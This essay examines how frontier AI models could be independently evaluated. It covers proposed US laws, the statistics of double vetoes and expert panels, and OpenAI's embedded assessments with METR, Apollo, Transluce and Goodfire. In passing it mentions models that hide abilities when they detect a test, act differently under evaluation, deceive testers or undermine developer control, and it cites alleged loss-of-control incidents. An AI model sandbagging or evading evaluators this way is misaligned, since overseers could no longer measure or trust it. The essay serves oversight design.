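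Gottheimer introduced his own bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the model could help someone attack computer networks or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension.

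MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it could release its model. The developer would not have to agree with the NSA about what the model can do, so the bill comes closer to a binding order than to a binding finding. If the NSA recommended against releasing the model at all, the agency would have something close to a veto.

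The developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline, so a slow NSA review could make the order ineffective. Suppose the NSA finds on day 50 that Model M can design a new attack on hospital networks, but needs until day 70 to complete its review. Unless the final text lets the NSA act on a partial result, the developer could release the model on day 61. A developer might also gain from answering the NSA's questions slowly. The EU's two-week limit for qualified alerts avoids this problem because it starts only when the AI Office has a complete alert. Congress could similarly start the NSA's deadline only when the developer has made a complete submission.

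The FRONTIER Act is the main bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have the Commerce Department license private verification organisations. Every developer that has gross revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain one. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what happens when the organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

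The verification organisation must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Its determination doesn't bind the Secretary, who may consider the evidence afresh and do nothing. The Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires the Secretary to make a separate written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

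Under this bill, the Secretary therefore both finds the facts and gives the order. The Secretary's power is limited because a final order requires a finding, but no independent expert makes the final decision on that finding. The procedure would still have improved on what happened to Fable 5. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an unexplained letter could not lawfully have served that purpose. Commerce might have replied that its letter rested on some other ground.

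Congress could turn the referral into a binding finding by requiring the Secretary to accept the organisation's account of what the model can do and to decide only whether to suspend it. That would be unwise under the bill's present wording, which would have the organisations assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a value judgment of the kind that Mazur thought scientists had no special right to make. The developer would also hire the organisation whose findings bound the government.

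OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, has the least force of the three. Once CAISI had the staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but no one would judge its response, and it would then make its own decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

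In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line review for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) wrote that this is where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". She accepted that disclosure and later lawsuits would be enough for most risks, but argued that they would come too late for the worst ones because a court award can't undo a catastrophe. She also noted that the rule binds least when CAISI is busiest, and proposed a limited extension in place of automatic permission. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a different framework, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

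| Proposal | Who establishes the facts | Who must accept them | Who can stop a release | If the review runs late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Nobody, but the developer must generally carry out the recommendations | NSA, through its recommendations | Developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Verification organisation, then the Commerce Secretary | Nobody | Commerce Secretary, by a temporary order | No advance approval to wait for |
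| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody, but the developer must publish a response | Only the developer | Developer may release |

None of the proposals provides for binding findings of fact like those of Victoria's medical panels, and none has become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November and warned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

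### What a second veto gains

A bill that lets an agency block releases creates a double veto, because the company can already hold back its own model. The usual argument is that two checks catch more unsafe models than one. How many more depends on whether the company and the agency make the same mistakes.

Suppose a panel and a board each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent and both have to approve a release, a dangerous model gets out only when both miss it:

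0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

A safe model is released only if both veto holders clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the other 19% are blocked. Adding a second veto to a board's own reduces the share of dangerous models released from 20% to 4%, but raises the share of safe models blocked from 10% to 19%.

Whether the second veto is worthwhile depends on how many models are dangerous. If 5 in every 100 are, it stops 0.8 more dangerous releases per hundred models but also blocks about 8.6 more safe ones. A regulator should want it if releasing a dangerous model is at least 11 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That condition seems easily met for a model that could shut down hospitals, but this is much less obvious for one that makes fraud slightly cheaper.

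But the panel and the board will seldom be independent. Both may rely on the developer's test results or on the same outside evaluator's report. Suppose they share all their evidence and always reach the same verdict for half of the models, and judge independently for the other half. The chance of missing a dangerous model is then 12%, halfway between the 20% for identical verdicts and the 4% for independent ones.

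| Share of models judged on the same evidence | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 19% |
| Half | 12% | 14.5% |
| All | 20% | 10% |

As the overlap grows, the second veto's benefits and harms shrink in equal proportion. When the overlap is complete, the panel repeats the board's decision at additional expense.

The result could be worse if the panel's and the board's missed dangers overlap more than their false alarms. Some future model might hide an ability whenever it detects a test, as METR feared, and both bodies would miss it. If their false alarms still came from unrelated quirks in their tests, the double veto would release 20% of dangerous models, no fewer than before, and block 19% of safe ones. A second check on such a model would help only if the panel used a different kind of evidence, such as the training records or a look at the model's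 internal workings.

Two checkers may also each work less hard than one would alone, since each can count on the other to catch what it misses. If each one's miss rate rose from 20% to 45%, together they would release about 20% of dangerous models (0.45 × 0.45), about the same share as a single checker with the original miss rate.

Whether a binding finding produces the same figures as a double veto depends on which findings bind. If a company promises only to hold any model that the panel finds dangerous, its board can still hold a model that the panel finds safe, and the result is the same 4% and 19% as under the double veto. If findings of safety also bind, the board cannot hold back a model that the panel finds safe, even if the company's own staff think it is dangerous. The company then releases 20% of dangerous models, which is the panel's own miss rate. Making both kinds of finding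 binding on a regulator can reasonably be defended as fair to developers, but a company's own board should never have to ignore evidence that its model is dangerous.

### The case against binding force

Nobody elects the members of an expert panel, and a minister who must accept their findings can tell voters that the decision was not hers. The usual reply is that she still decides what to do and that the legislature chose the question. This reply is convincing when the panel has found that a model completed an attack in 3 of 10 runs. It is much less convincing when the question contains a word like "acceptable", or when the finding triggers its consequence automatically, as with a prohibited subsidy, because the panel is then making policy. The objection is weak when findings bind a company's release board, since voters have no control over that board.

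Binding force also makes mistakes last longer. A board that notices a faulty test can ignore an advisory finding immediately, but must follow a binding one until it is reopened. Letting findings expire, as the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders do, would limit the damage, and so would a right to reopen them on new evidence. A company that wants a finding reopened should have to show that it could not have submitted the evidence before the record closed. Otherwise, it would save its best tests for a second attempt. Waiting is more dangerous when the panel has wrongly cleared a model. If a hobbyist uses Model M to break into a network a week after the panel found that this couldn't be done, a regulator should be able to set the finding aside at once.

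These remedies only partly answer the objection, because they deal with errors that somebody can demonstrate, and a panel may also be wrong in ways nobody can prove for years. In the earlier model of a biased board, the public did better with a free board when the panel's typical mistake was larger than the board's bias and the board could spot that mistake. An AI panel in its first year might well be in that position.

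A binding finding will attract more legal challenges than an advisory one. Limiting the grounds of challenge keeps courts from retrying the science, but it moves some of the dispute to an earlier stage. Companies will argue over the wording of the question put to the panel, and may submit ten thousand pages of test logs on the day the record closes. Deadlines and limits on length would help. There is also less reason to put everything on hold during a lawsuit than there would be with a veto, because the finding can stand while the company releases the model, provided the company is willing to defend the release on the assumption that the finding is true. This advantage disappears where a law or a promise turns the finding into a prohibition.

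The hardest objection to answer is that if a panel's findings are final, anyone who dislikes them has to change the panel's members. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, issued rulings that took effect unless every WTO member agreed to reject them. The United States objected to how the body was using this power. Unable to reject individual rulings on its own, it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear appeals.

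Governments sometimes remove the members of advisory panels too. New administrations dismissed every member of the EPA's clean air committee in 2021 and again in 2025, even though the agency was always free to depart from the committee's advice. The agency had to explain any departure, and that requirement was apparently enough reason to replace the members. Keeping a panel advisory therefore protects it only partly, but opponents of a binding panel have more to gain and will probably try harder to replace its members.

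Making its findings final might also make the panel too cautious. Its members would be blamed if a model they had cleared did great harm, but would get little credit if a useful one came out on time. Experts can lean toward caution even when their votes are only advisory, though, as Canen and Iaryczower found on some FDA committees. An advisory panel may even exaggerate more than a binding one if it expects the board to discount its advice.

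The best protection is to bind the board to a measurement and a probability, and to let the board or the legislature set the standard of proof. A timid panel could still overstate the probability of danger. Its overseer could check for this by mixing older models with well-known abilities into the panel's tests and counting how often it calls a harmless one dangerous.

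## How a panel keeps its credibility

Testing a panel on models whose abilities are already known works only if the panel's overseer wants an honest answer. A government or company that expects an unwelcome finding can replace the experts, pay them, withhold evidence from them or cut pages from their report.

### Appointment and removal

David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before they change a drug's legal class. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in the lowest class, and the government moved it to a higher one anyway. In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than LSD or ecstasy. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, forced him out, writing that he could not have "public confusion between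 scientific advice and policy". Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

Scientists then pressed the government for a written promise, and in March 2010 it published its *Principles of scientific advice to government*. Under these principles, advisers are free to publish and present their research, and should work without political interference. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and should publicly explain any decision that departs from the advice. Advisers, in return, should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Nutt's lecture would have been much easier to defend under these rules. But no court enforces them. In 2011 Parliament also made it easier to reshape the council by dropping a requirement that its members include people from six named fields, such as medicine and chemistry.

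The American case went much further. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 of its members, calling for a "clean sweep" to restore public confidence. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them known vaccine critics. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B dose at birth. In January 2026 the health department shortened the list of vaccines it recommended for all children without asking the new committee to vote.

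In March 2026, after medical societies sued, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the January changes, the appointments of 13 new members, and the votes the new committee had taken. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the federal law on advisory committees, which requires them to have a fairly balanced membership and to be protected from inappropriate influence by whoever appoints them. The ruling was preliminary, and suspending an appointment does not reinstate the previous member.

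Murphy could act because Congress had written the balance requirement into a statute, which gave the medical societies grounds to sue. The British principles gave Nutt no such grounds. Still, the American remedy took nine months, and by then several states had formed alliances to issue their own vaccine advice and the American Academy of Pediatrics had published a separate schedule. Nutt also set up a rival committee within a few months of his dismissal. In both cases the public ended up with competing experts, which makes it easier for people to find some who agree with them.

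The two bodies' advice also differed in legal force. The drugs council could only advise, and the minister removed one outspoken chair. The vaccine committee's recommendations helped determine which vaccines insurers had to cover and which poor children received free, and the minister removed all of its members. These cases fit the worry that a panel with more legal force will attract more determined attempts to capture it, though two cases can't establish a rule.

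Fixed terms are the usual safeguard, but Kennedy ended the vaccine committee members' terms early. A term protects an expert only if nobody can cut it short without a good reason, such as misconduct, and someone outside the government or company can judge that reason. Staggered appointments by several bodies would also help, because no single official could then replace the whole panel at once. The arguments for these two measures rest on plausible reasoning rather than evidence, but the vaccine case offers some evidence that a balance rule is useful when outsiders can sue under it.

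### Money and interests

Kennedy justified the removals by claiming that conflicts of interest had compromised the committee. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2025) checked its members' disclosures and found that the share reporting a financial conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. A panel therefore needs conflict-of-interest rules both to keep its members honest and to protect them from accusations that nobody can check.

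The United Nations faced the problem of keeping a panel credible on a larger scale when it set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits and doesn't judge individual models. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and each must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts.

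The limit on affiliations stops one company or university from filling the panel, but it doesn't address indirect support. Ten researchers at ten universities could all depend on grants or free computing from the same developer. Disclosure can reveal this only if it covers a member's laboratory and institution as well as the member's own income. It also has to be public, because otherwise everyone outside the UN's staff has to trust them to spot conflicts.

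A stricter rule would exclude anyone with ties to the industry. In AI this would remove many of the people who have actually trained a frontier model, and a small calculation shows what a panel might lose. Suppose ten panellists each estimate how often Model M can complete a network intrusion, and the panel reports their average. Experts with industry ties typically miss the true rate by 10 percentage points, in random directions, and also share a lean of 3 points towards making the model look safe. Experts without ties have no lean but know less, and typically miss by 16 points. Averaging reduces the random errors but leaves a shared lean untouched, so the expected squared errors are:

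with ties: 3² + 10²/10 = 19

without ties: 16²/10 = 25.6

The panel with ties is more accurate here until the shared lean reaches about 4 points. With 40 panellists that threshold falls to about 2 points, because averaging more independent experts' estimates cancels most of their individual errors. A large panel can therefore adopt a strict rule against ties that might badly weaken a small one. The calculation leaves out trust, and a panel that is accurate but widely suspected of favouring the industry may not persuade anybody.

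Some financial ties also matter more than others. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Kanter, then publishing as Pham-Kanter, examined 15 years of votes on drugs. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had about 50% higher odds of voting for its product. Members who also had interests in its competitors showed no clear bias in its favour. Kanter could not randomly assign the ties, so some members may have worked for a company because they already believed in its drugs. But her results suggest that a panel should worry most about members with financial ties to only one developer.

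Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but the restriction would leave each evaluator with only one company to please, at least for a while. A panel could reduce that danger by moving people between developers after a break, provided the break is short enough for specialists to make a living.

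The best evidence on who should pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants. Those plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team remeasured some of the results. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

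The experiment tested all these changes together, so we can't separate the effect of the funding source from that of the second measurement. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than measuring whether a model deceives people. Still, random assignment makes this evidence far stronger than the evidence for most safeguards in this field. A levy on developers could pay for a similar arrangement in AI.

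### Access and time

An independent panel can still produce a useless finding if it sees too little. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that found that outsiders could not reliably judge developers' safety claims, proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, the auditor continuously verifies the developer's conduct, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

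These levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. Another paper from the same month, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, classifies the access on which a conclusion is based. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers but learns little else. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works and substantial information from the developer. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can fully examine the model's internal workings and gets comprehensive information about it.

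More access to a model doesn't automatically bring more assurance. An evaluator could have white-box access for two days and learn very little, or spend months testing the wrong version. A finding should therefore state what access the evaluator had, for how long and to which version, as well as the result.

Testers have often had little time with a model before its release. They had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its forthcoming models. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 that spring and about four weeks with GPT-5 in the summer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations.

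If a team searching for a serious flaw would find one every 15 working days on average, and its chance of success is the same each day, it has a 28% chance of finding a flaw in 5 days, 63% in 15 days and 74% in 20. In practice, testers spend the first days getting their software to work, and one person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities emerged only two months in. The real chance of finding a flaw in a very short period is therefore even lower than calculated here.

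Time also limited the Hugging Face investigation. The outside researchers at first had only two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. With more time, they could have read more of the records themselves instead of leaving so much to unreliable AI agents.

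Starting an evaluation late can be as harmful as finishing it early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to alarms, which testers can't judge by prompting a model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo had a commercial reason to argue this, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the breach supports the first two points.

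### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its systems, records and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

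ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of its models. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and saved versions, training data and results, flagged behaviour |
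| METR | Look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI missed | Saved versions, test records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and past records |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training and help to correct faults | Internal models and systems |

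(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.)

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and Apollo's six researchers have four months. But the main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. That makes the work closer to technical help than to an independent assessment.

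Transluce and Apollo have disclosed the most about their terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will have six weeks for the pilot, starting in early December. OpenAI had to approve each staff member and could screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

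Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates.

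Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, even if the employee contacts them first. Suppose 5 of 200 relevant employees know about a serious problem. If assessors interviewed ten people at random, they would have about a 23% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chose the ten and wanted to hide the problem, the chance would be zero. Under either method, the best hope is that one of the five comes forward, which is less likely if the company will hear about it first.

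This is a realistic worry at OpenAI, where one team had noticed the warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who could talk freely to that team might have recognised how serious the signs were.

The company also dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of that breach. According to the newsletter thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

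### The pledge and the accord

The critics mainly complain that all this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

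Critics also object to the choice of subjects. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of harmful behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also argued in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

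Some of the critics have interests of their own. Korbak had just lost his job at the company, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing it, as the magazine disclosed. But their central claim doesn't depend on their word, since Transluce, which accepted the terms, also says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can request a statement from the company about things they have learned informally. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September, when the lack of standards was just as obvious. The second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for 2027 will be a better test. They intend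 it to last about eight weeks, with more models and with information on how test results affect release decisions.

OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that it relies on companies to police themselves.

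Four limited assessments may well satisfy the accord, which calls for independent assessment, but break the pledge, which specified the kind of access. Neither gives assessors a right they could enforce if OpenAI cut the programme short. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have a legal right to a developer's records, though the developer would still choose and pay them.

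Limited access may also prevent a panel from reaching a conclusion. In December, researchers at Nightingale warned that the restrictions could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. An inconclusive result would be acceptable if Apollo reported it plainly, and its agreement allows it to list the questions it could not assess. But OpenAI or its customers could then cite the assessment as if it had cleared the models.

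### How the experts reach a judgment

Panellists who have seen the same evidence can still make their finding less reliable by hearing one another's views too early. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. Each student answered each question five times. Some could see the others' answers between rounds, and their estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. The participants also became more confident.

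Suppose five experts estimate Model M's success rate, and each typically misses by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the five typically misses by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If an eminent chair speaks first and the others move towards her estimate, so that their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average typically misses by about 8.2 points. The panel is then only slightly more accurate than a single expert, although its members' agreement makes the finding look stronger.

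To limit members' influence on one another, each panellist writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before the first meeting, and the panel keeps these first judgments on file. This takes almost no effort. The FDA adopted a similar idea in 2007, when it told its advisory committees to vote simultaneously instead of one by one so that members couldn't follow the early votes.

Panel members should still discuss their judgments with each other. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in a large forecasting tournament in the early 2010s that people working in teams made better predictions than people working alone. Discussion helps when someone has noticed a fault that the others missed, and a panel can get more from it by letting each side question the other's evidence, as in the science court. A sensible procedure is to collect private estimates, discuss the reasons behind them, and then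 collect a second set. The evidence for collecting private estimates first is good, though it comes from students and forecasters, not from safety panels.

The panel should give its confidence as a number. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked volunteers to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. Many readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they had the official definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. A release board that reads "Model M is unlikely to complete the intrusion" might similarly take this to mean a 5% chance or a 35% chance.

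A panel should explain its dissents. When the American clean air committee split before the 2024 soot limit was set, readers could see that the majority and the minority both wanted a stricter limit. A bare statement that the committee was divided would have hidden that. On an AI panel, the dissenters should give their own probability and identify the evidence they read differently. Suppose ten members put the chance of a dangerous ability at 60% and two put it at 45%. A board that holds models back at 10% would make the same decision on either estimate. If the two put it at 2%, their estimate would change the decision, so the board needs to know their reasons.

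Publishing dissent makes it easier for a company to quote whichever opinion suits it, but the alternative is a forced consensus that may collapse as soon as a member disagrees with it in an interview. There is little direct evidence on which approach does more for a panel's reputation, so the argument for publishing dissent rests mainly on its usefulness to the reader.

Repeating a panel's tests would catch a different kind of mistake, such as a faulty network or a scoring error. The Gujarat auditors knew a second team might remeasure their results, which may be one reason they became more honest. An AI panel could store its software and records with a body that outsiders trust, and a second team could rerun a random tenth of the tests. The developer would have to preserve the exact model, or the second team might get a different result and be unable to tell whether the panel or the model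 had changed. When the model is secret, only people with clearance can rerun the tests. Everyone else must then trust the second team instead of the first, which is an improvement only if the two teams are independent.

### What the public may read

Companies and evaluators fought over publication before the embedded assessments began. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that by October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried about trade secrets. Another person with experience of such dealings pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

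Evaluators have accepted different degrees of company control over their reports. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR wrote the public report itself. The second arrangement is better because a company that controls only the facts can't soften the conclusion, although it can still leave a conclusion without visible support by withholding facts.

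The November agreements follow the second model with some additions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer check, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce has editorial control of its report and a similar right to disclose when restrictions have affected its conclusions.

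Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is useful because readers can learn from a company's silence only if they know it had a chance to speak. Suppose OpenAI would refuse to confirm 80% of damaging statements and, for honest reasons of secrecy, 30% of harmless ones. If 20% of all statements are damaging, a refusal raises the chance that a given statement is damaging to 40%. The refusal is evidence that the statement is damaging, but the statement is still more likely to be harmless.

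OpenAI has another reason to be careful about what it confirms. In the same week as the agreements, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Any formal statement about a safety problem could become evidence in that case. A law that kept such statements out of court would encourage candour, but it would also deprive injured people of evidence.

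Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. This restriction is harder to defend than its others. The Hugging Face breach occurred during an internal evaluation, and Apollo had argued that some of the worst dangers would arise before release. Transluce could therefore discover such a danger and be unable to tell the public. A secret model's technical details may need protection, but saying that an unnamed internal model often deceived its testers would hardly help a competitor.

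The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so it will not have to rely on OpenAI's leaders to learn what Transluce found. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to the committee. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so nobody outside OpenAI decides whether a redaction was justified. A neutral reviewer with a duty of secrecy could compare the full report with the public one and certify that the redactions had not changed the meaning. Judges already inspect confidential documents privately, which suggests the idea is workable, but no AI developer has yet shown how it would perform.

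Some delay before publication is legitimate, because publishing a working jailbreak the day a tester finds it would help attackers. OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But an open-ended delay can be used to bury a finding. Security researchers have long given software companies a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it. A panel could publish the existence and severity of a problem immediately and withhold the method until a similar deadline.

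The same division makes a public log of responses possible. Each entry would give the date of a finding, its severity, the company's answer and whether anyone had retested the repair. An entry such as "severe safeguard failure, reported 3 March, repaired 9 March, not retested" would give an attacker almost no help. The log would have spared Casper and his co-authors much of their search through scattered documents, and readers could see immediately when a company had not answered. The panel should decide when to close an entry, as the NTSB does with its recommendations, because a company that closes its own entries will tend to count a promise as a repair.
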